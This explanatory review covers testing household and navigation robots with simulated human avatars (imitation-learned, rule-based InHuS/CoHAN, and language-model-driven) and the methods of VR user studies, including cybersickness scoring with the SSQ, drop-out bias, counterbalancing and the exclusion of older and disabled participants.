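An avatar with a policy learned from recordings can react to a new robot. The best-known example is *Overcooked-AI* (2019), in which two players cook and serve soup together in a small kitchen. Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing in pairs, trained a model to imitate them, and then trained an agent with this model as its partner. The agent generally worked better with real people than did agents trained with copies of themselves.

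This suggests that even an imperfect imitation of people can be a useful training partner. But the kitchen is a simplified two-dimensional grid, as Puig and colleagues point out, and a player has only a few possible moves. In a simulated home, the avatar must also choose how fast to walk, how much room to leave and when to give up waiting.

The imitation is likely to be worst in the situations that matter most for safety. If the robots in the recordings always stopped in time, the model has no examples of what people do when a robot doesn't stop. The model will still produce movement, and the simulation won't show that it is a guess. Small errors can also build up, as they did when Li and colleagues trained a policy on recordings of people lifting a virtual cauldron.

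Running a learned avatar 17,000 times gives a precise collision rate for that avatar, but how well the rate matches real people still depends on the few dozen participants the avatar learned from. Researchers can measure the match only by testing the robot with people who weren't in the recordings.

### Avatars that get in the way

Developers can also write rules that make an avatar react, instead of having it imitate recordings. Favier, Singamaneni and Alami designed such an avatar at LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse (*An Intelligent Human Simulation (InHuS)*, 2021). They wanted to test robots with something closer to a person than simulated pedestrians that only follow a path or avoid collisions.

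If a robot blocks the InHuS avatar's way, the avatar walks up to it and waits for it to move instead of looking for a detour. This shows the robot where the avatar is trying to go. Developers can also give the avatar "attitudes", such as stopping for a few seconds to look at the robot or repeatedly stepping in front of it, as a child might in play.

In *Simulating Intelligent Human Agents for Intricate Social Robot Navigation* (2021), the same researchers added a planner called CoHAN, which predicts how others will move and plans around them. By adjusting it, developers can make the avatar more or less willing to leave its path. The researchers tried the avatar in a corridor just wide enough for two:

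| Avatar | Robot's software | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard navigation | Both stopped and started several times before they got past each other |
| With CoHAN | Standard navigation | The avatar moved aside early and had to stop, but the robot didn't |
| With CoHAN | CoHAN | Both moved aside early and passed smoothly |

The first two rows show how much the choice of avatar matters. The robot used the same software in both and was late to move aside, but the more skilful avatar prevented most of the trouble. A developer who tested only with that avatar might have missed the robot's fault.

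The third result is the smoothest but also the hardest to interpret. The avatar and the robot ran separate copies of CoHAN, so each moved in ways the other's planner was designed to predict. A person doesn't plan with CoHAN and might well choose the same side as the robot.

Singamaneni, Favier and Alami (2021), in *Human-Aware Navigation Planner for Diverse Human-Robot Contexts*, tested the CoHAN planner with three kinds of avatar: those a human operator moved with a joystick, those the simulator moved, and those that followed the path the robot had predicted for them. The third kind is an ideal case because the robot's predictions are always correct. If a robot does well with these avatars but badly with the joystick-controlled ones, its predictions about people are probably at fault.

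Other developers can use similar avatars without building their own. *HuNavSim* (2023) offers a set of individual reactions to a robot and measures for comparing navigation methods. A new version, *HuNavSim 2.0* (Escudero-Jiménez, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues, 2025), works with widely used robot simulators such as Gazebo and NVIDIA's Isaac Sim.

The corridor tests compared avatars with each other, not with live people. In *Challenging Human-Aware Robot Navigation with an Intelligent Human Simulation System* (2022), the LAAS researchers call real-life tests with people mandatory for a mature system and recommend using their simulator for tuning and debugging first. The simulator suits this purpose well because a developer can repeat an encounter with a stubborn avatar fifty times in an afternoon, which would be unpleasant for a live participant.

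### Avatars run by language models

A language model can give an avatar a much wider range of behaviour than a few programmed attitudes can. *PARTNR* used a language model to control its simulated human, but the robot looked far more helpful in tests with this avatar than it was with live participants. The planner that did better with the avatar was the slower one with live participants.

The 2026 experiments by Dongre and Hakkani-Tür and by Szlatincsán and colleagues used newer language models, but neither included live participants. A newer model might behave more like a person, or it might just be better at the task, which is different because real people forget things, change their minds and get impatient with slow robots.

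An avatar controlled by a language model may not be faster than a person. Even with the faster planner, *PARTNR*'s automated episodes took an average of 25 minutes of real time, while people took three to five minutes per task. Automated episodes can run in parallel and require no recruiting, but Habitat loses its speed advantage over a live participant when both the avatar and the robot have to wait for a language model.

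### Checking avatars against people

Automated avatars can still make live sessions more productive. Developers could run a new policy through thousands of automated episodes, find the doorways and corners where it performs badly, and concentrate the live sessions there. Participants would then encounter difficult situations more often. The collision rate would be higher than in ordinary use, so developers shouldn't report it as the rate to expect at home.

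Developers who want to use avatars to choose between robots need to know whether tests with avatars would rank the robots in the same order as tests with people. The two policies in Habitat were too few to show this. With five policies, a random ranking would have only a 1 in 120 chance of getting the whole order right.

*RESONATE* could be used to make this comparison for eight methods. Trepella and colleagues have published their navigation software, settings, participants' ratings and recorded paths, and HuNavSim uses the same robotics framework, ROS 2. Researchers could recreate the scenarios, run all eight methods among automated avatars, and compare the results with the volunteers'.

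One of Trepella and colleagues' scenarios would be a suitable check on the LAAS avatar that keeps stepping in front of the robot. They told a volunteer to do much the same thing from about 50 centimetres away, and the robot still reached its goal in 37 of 40 runs. If the robot often got stuck with the avatar, the avatar would probably be too obstructive. Smaller differences between the two sets of results would be harder to interpret, because five runs per method with a volunteer are too few to rank the methods precisely.

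## How do sickness, tiredness and practice affect participants and results?

By the fiftieth episode, a live participant may feel sick, tired or bored, or may have become much better at the controls, whereas an automated avatar behaves as it did in the first. Any of these changes in participants can affect how fast they work with a robot and how they rate it. Researchers can stop most of these changes from favouring one robot by varying the order in which people meet the robots, but they will still lack the opinions of people who felt too ill to finish or whom they never admitted to the study.

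### Why a headset can make people ill

When a person in a headset uses a touchpad to follow a robot down a virtual hallway, their eyes register forward movement while the balance organs in their inner ears register that they are standing still. Sensory conflict theory attributes cybersickness to this kind of mismatch. In *Beyond the Lab*, Gottsacker, Bruder and colleagues (2026) mention two other theories. In one, cybersickness comes from a prolonged struggle to keep one's balance. In the other, it occurs because the body responds to conflicting signals as if it had been poisoned. They add that researchers still don't fully understand the causes.

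In iGibson 2.0, Li and colleagues made the avatar's head follow the headset without delay, which reduces the conflict when people look around. But sliding between rooms with the touchpad creates conflict, because people see the movement and don't feel it.

Participants who use a keyboard may also get sick. *Cyber sickness in low-immersive, semi-immersive, and fully immersive virtual reality* cites research in which some people became sick while playing a game on an ordinary television.

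### A score for feeling sick

Most researchers measure cybersickness with the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire (SSQ), which its developers wrote for military flight simulators. It lists 16 symptoms, and people rate each from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The symptoms belong to three overlapping groups: nausea, *oculomotor* symptoms (mostly eye strain and trouble focusing) and disorientation. The total score is

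total = 3.74 × (nausea + oculomotor + disorientation)

where each term is the sum of the ratings in that group. Someone with slightly blurred vision and slight difficulty focusing gives two ratings of 1. Both symptoms count as oculomotor and as disorientation, so the total is 3.74 × (0 + 2 + 2), or about 15.

Traditionally, a sickness score of 10 to 15 indicates significant symptoms, and a score above 20 indicates a problem with the simulator. Two slight eye symptoms are enough to reach 15. These thresholds come from military personnel in flight simulators, and Saredakis, Szpak and colleagues (2020) caution in *Factors Associated With Virtual Reality Sickness in Head-Mounted Displays* that they may not suit other people.

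Each of the three groups also has its own score, with its own multiplier. Some researchers have mistakenly added up these multiplied scores and then multiplied the sum by 3.74, which in the example above would turn a total of 15 into 161. It is worth checking the arithmetic behind an extremely high SSQ score before attributing it to the headset.

*Examination of Cybersickness in Virtual Reality* (2023) found that symptoms fade substantially after people take the headset off, so a questionnaire at the end can miss much of what they felt. Repeating the SSQ during a session takes a long time and, as *Peripheral Teleportation* (2025) points out, could lead people to report more symptoms. The Fast Motion Sickness scale is simpler because people only give a single number for how sick they feel.

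This scale would fit easily into a study like *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, which paused about 50 times per person so they could rate the robot. If participants also rated their sickness at every few pauses, the researchers could check whether people gave the robot lower scores when they felt worse.

### Typical scores and drop-out rates

Saredakis and colleagues combined the results of 55 articles with 3,016 participants. The average SSQ score was 28, well above the traditional threshold for a problem simulator. These are the averages for different ways of moving and lengths of exposure:

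| Experiments | Average SSQ score |
|---|---|
| Moving with a controller | 32.5 |
| Staying in one place | 28.0 |
| Physically walking | 17.0 |
| Under 10 minutes | 23.5 |
| 10 to 19 minutes | 33.4 |
| 20 minutes or more | 27.4 |

Walking probably causes less sickness because people feel the movement they see. Two studies in the meta-analysis support this by directly comparing ways of moving. In Llorach and colleagues' study, people who moved with a game controller had a sickness score of 32 and 13% of them dropped out, while those who walked scored 16 and none dropped out. In Christou and Aristidou's study, people scored 36 when they pointed in the direction they wanted to travel and 18 when they teleported. If this difference holds more generally, Habitat's teleportation should cause less sickness than iGibson 2.0's sliding.

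The lower sickness scores in experiments lasting 20 minutes or more may reflect calmer content rather than recovery. Many of the experiments lasting 10 to 19 minutes used games, which produced the highest scores, while half of the longest used calmer scenes or simple shapes. An older study by Stanney and colleagues, also in the meta-analysis, gives clearer evidence on exposure time. It assigned 240 people to each of four durations, and the average score rose steadily from 20 after 15 minutes to 32 after an hour.

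In the 46 experiments that reported drop-outs, an average of 15.6% of participants dropped out because of sickness, or about three people in a study of 20. The rate ranged from 0% to 100%. The true average may be different because other experiments didn't report drop-outs.

Headsets have improved since Saredakis and colleagues searched for articles in October 2018, but more recent studies still find many symptoms. In *Impact of sensorimotor mismatch on virtual reality sickness and user experience*, 28% of participants scored above 20 after a seated task of only ten minutes. In *Acceptability, Usability, and Insights Into Cybersickness Levels*, scores averaged 30 and ranged from 0 to 120.

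Gottsacker and colleagues put 263 owners of recent Meta Quest headsets on a virtual fairground ride designed to make them sick. Sickness scores rose by an average of 58 points, and about half the participants reached the top of the scale for feeling sick during the session. Following a robot through a warehouse should be much milder, so these results are more useful for showing who gets sick than for predicting how sick a robot study would make them.

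### Other reasons to feel bad in a headset

The SSQ also covers fatigue and difficulty concentrating, so a person who slept badly can score points before the study begins. In *A controlled trial of a co-designed virtual reality experience to support wellbeing*, students averaged 30 before they put on a headset and 18 afterwards. Without the first measurement, the researchers might have blamed the headset for symptoms the students already had.

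Some discomfort comes from wearing the headset. *Effectiveness and Adverse Effects of Immersive Technologies Used for Rehabilitation*, a review of treatments for neck pain, describes a study in which patients complained about the headset's weight but reported no typical sickness symptoms. A sore neck could affect a robot study, because participants who avoid turning their heads will take longer to notice a robot beside them.

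Eye strain is common too. Nursing students in *Development of an immersive fall management program for nursing students* rated difficulty focusing and eye strain at about 0.6 on average, and vertigo at only 0.06. A participant with tired eyes may have trouble reading a robot's screen or noticing a small gesture, even if they don't feel ill.

Researchers need to ask about mental effort and boredom separately from sickness, because steering an avatar can be demanding or dull without making anyone ill. Boredom is harder to detect because a bored person may stop thinking about the answers. *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* divided the sessions into ten-minute intervals and checked how accurately outside observers guessed the ratings in each. The accuracy was stable, which the researchers take as a sign that participants' movements and expressions didn't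 change much over time.

That check is less informative about the ratings themselves, because even with both the face and the map, the observers' guesses were off by an average of about one point on a five-point scale. If participants had grown tired and rated the robot a quarter of a point lower by the end, the change could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Precautions and what they do to the data

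Some robot studies try to avoid sickness without measuring it. The plan for the SEAN-VR demonstration had no sickness questionnaire. Instead, Zhang and colleagues would ask participants to speak up if they felt dizzy or disoriented. If someone did, the researchers would stop the simulation and help them take the headset off. This protects people who become clearly unwell, but it misses anyone who feels slightly queasy, says nothing and rates the robot lower as a result.

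Warning participants about sickness may itself affect how sick they feel. In Gottsacker and colleagues' study, people who expected to feel sick reported more symptoms, and expectation predicted symptoms more strongly and consistently than age or sex did. The paper also cites an experiment in which warnings about side effects increased cybersickness unless the researchers framed them positively. Participants need to know the risks, so it is sensible to give everyone the same calm explanation. Otherwise, ratings may differ simply because one experimenter sounded more worried than another.

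Zhang and colleagues limited SEAN-VR sessions to two minutes so that many people at a conference could try the system, which also gave symptoms little time to build up. They recorded no data during the demonstration. A study with sessions this short would capture first impressions but miss the irritation of being repeatedly led the wrong way. A slow robot might also run out of time before reaching its destination, so people would rate it without seeing whether it got there.

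Agrawal and colleagues chose a speed of 0.85 metres a second for their viewpoint study to reduce motion sickness. They note that this is at the lower end of average walking speeds. They didn't use a sickness questionnaire, so we can't tell whether the slow pace reduced sickness.

Slower walking also gives participants more time to notice a robot's nod or see which way it is turning. If a robot drives towards a pedestrian at 0.6 metres a second and the pedestrian walks at 0.85, they close the last 2.5 metres between them in 1.7 seconds. If the pedestrian walks at 1.3 metres a second, this takes 1.3 seconds. The slower walker has about 30% longer, so the robot may seem clearer and less abrupt than it would to someone hurrying down a hospital corridor.

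Drop-outs can distort the results more directly. Suppose 20 people follow a robot that makes sharp turns. Seventeen finish and rate it 4 out of 5. The other three feel ill and leave, but would have rated it 2. The published average is 4.0, but the average for all 20 would have been 3.7. The robot may have contributed to their sickness, because people have to turn sharply to keep up with it.

*Dynamic Field of View Reduction Related to Subjective Sickness Measures* (2024) tested whether narrowing the headset wearer's view reduces sickness. Three of the 33 participants, all in the untreated group, quit because of nausea, and the researchers excluded their data. This removed some of the sickest people from that group, so it probably made the treatment look less effective. In a robot study, researchers should at least report how many people stopped with each robot and include any ratings they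 gave before stopping.

### When robot B always comes second

Imagine two robots, A and B, that run exactly the same software. Every participant tidies a virtual kitchen with A and then with B. By the second round they know the controls, so they finish faster. They are also tired, so they give lower ratings:

| | Robot A, always first | Robot B, always second |
|---|---|---|
| Time to tidy the kitchen | 60 seconds | 52 seconds |
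| Comfort rating, out of 5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

A developer would conclude that B is more efficient but less pleasant, even though the robots are identical. Recruiting more people wouldn't help, because they would all be more practised and more tired by the time they used B.

The usual solution is *counterbalancing*, in which half the participants start with A and half with B. Each robot then gets as many fresh participants as practised ones, and both robots average 56 seconds and a rating of 3.8. Puig and colleagues balanced the order of Habitat's three conditions for this reason.

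With more conditions, there are too many possible orders to use them all. Agrawal and colleagues had nine conditions and used a *Williams Latin square*, a set of orders in which every condition appears equally often in each position and follows every other condition equally often. A complete set for nine conditions has 18 orders. Their 24 participants couldn't be divided evenly among these, so the balance can only have been approximate.

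Researchers sometimes choose a fixed order deliberately. *The Effects of Cognitive–Perceptual Style on the Multilevel Organization of Postural Control* always put virtual reality last so that its after-effects couldn't influence the other conditions. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of virtual reality from that of order. They think the order mattered little because each trial lasted only a minute. That is plausible, but the same argument wouldn't hold for a 45-minute robot study.

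The order of sessions can strongly affect how much sickness people report. In *Preregistered test of whether a virtual nose reduces cybersickness*, people took part in two headset sessions, one with a nose drawn into their view and one without. They reported clearly more sickness in the first session than in the second, whichever version came first. If researchers comparing robots in this way always tested the same robot first, they could blame it for sickness that had more to do with people's first time in the headset.

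The researchers had counterbalanced the sessions, so the order didn't bias the comparison. It still added variation that could have hidden a small effect of the nose, so they added order to their statistical analysis, and still found no effect. A similar model for a robot study might be

rating = baseline + robot effect + order effect + personal tendency + chance

where the personal tendency allows for people who rate everything high or low. Such a model can make a counterbalanced comparison more precise. It can't rescue a study in which B always came second. In the kitchen example, B's 8-second lead could be all practice, all due to the robot, or any mixture of the two, and every version fits the data equally well.

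### What counterbalancing can't repair

Counterbalancing works best when going second has the same effect whichever robot came first. Suppose instead that A makes jerky turns that leave people queasy, while B drives smoothly. People would rate A 3.0 and B 4.0 if they met only one of them. But those who meet A first still feel ill when they meet B, and take 0.6 off its rating:

| Order | Rating of A | Rating of B |
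|---|---|---|
| A first | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| B first | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The true difference is 1.0, but the study finds 0.7. Adding an order effect to the model doesn't help, because the model assumes that this effect is the same for both robots. The researchers could instead use only each person's rating of the first robot they met. This gives the correct 1.0, but it uses half the data and loses the benefit of having each person rate both robots.

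Breaks reduce this problem if they are long enough. *Do Not Immerse and Drive?* (2025) used the same kind of fairground ride as a later study by Gottsacker and colleagues, who report that the earlier group's average SSQ score took 90 minutes to return to normal. Robot studies should cause milder symptoms, but a five-minute break may not be enough for someone who already feels sick.

Breaks can also have drawbacks. *Rest Intervals during Virtual Reality Gaming Augments Standing Postural Sway Disturbance* compared 50 minutes of continuous play with five ten-minute blocks separated by ten-minute breaks, and found that play with breaks disturbed standing balance more. This may be because people had to readjust each time they took the headset off and put it back on. The researchers held the two sessions at least 24 hours apart. Similar gaps in a robot study would give people time to recover between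 robots, but some might not come back.

Practice trials deal with a different problem, which is that participants improve rapidly at the start. Agrawal and colleagues gave people one introductory trial with the headset and the questionnaires. *Cybersickness and Its Severity Arising from Virtual Reality Content* describes a longer tutorial with six scenes, meant to make people comfortable with the controls and reduce the influence of their expectations. In a robot study, it would be better for participants to practise without either of the robots being tested, since practising with one of them would teach them how it behaves before the comparison begins.

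Even with practice, a participant's second encounter won't feel like a first one, so developers studying first reactions need different participants for each robot.

### The people whom headset studies leave out

Household robots are often meant to help older and disabled people, but these groups can be hard to include in headset studies. For example, SEAN-VR allowed contact lenses but not glasses, which would exclude many older people.

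The evidence on age and sickness is mixed. Gottsacker and colleagues found that symptoms decreased with age by 0.65 SSQ points a year, so a 65-year-old would score 26 points lower than a 25-year-old. But all their participants owned a headset, and older people who get sick easily may be less likely to buy one. Saredakis and colleagues also found lower scores in groups with an average age of at least 35, at 14 compared with 28 in younger groups. However, there were only four of these older groups, with 64 people in total. Most of them also saw the calm scenes that caused the least sickness.

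Average scores can also hide severe symptoms in a few participants. In *Cycling and Spatial Navigation in an Enriched, Immersive 3D Virtual Park Environment*, younger and older adults showed similar changes in their SSQ scores, and the researchers judged the effects acceptable overall. But four people, a tenth of the sample, withdrew with severe symptoms, and three of them were older. Four withdrawals are too few to show that older people are at greater risk, but an older participant may be unable to finish even when the average score is low.

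Health conditions can also make a difference. In *Acceptability, Usability, and Insights Into Cybersickness Levels*, people with depressive symptoms had more nausea and eye symptoms than the average in earlier research, while the healthy group's overall score was below average. In the review of neck-pain treatments, some patients couldn't complete their treatment because of headaches, fatigue or visual disturbances.

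Gottsacker and colleagues excluded people over 65 and those with balance disorders, movement disorders, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. This was reasonable for a ride designed to make people sick. A robot study that applied the same rules would exclude many of the people who might need the robot most, and whose encounters with it could be quite different from other people's. For example, someone with a balance disorder may need to hold on to the furniture while the robot passes, and someone with dementia may forget why the robot is there.

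Making the headset more comfortable would solve only part of this. A participant who uses a wheelchair might complete a session without feeling sick, but with an avatar that walks. The robot would then adjust to a walking person's width and turning circle, so the participant would be rating how it behaves around a body that moves differently from their own. To test this properly, developers would need an avatar in a wheelchair, with controls that match how the participant moves. For participants who can't tolerate a headset, developers could use a browser for questions about the order of tasks, and a slow physical robot with a member of staff at the stop button for questions about distance.
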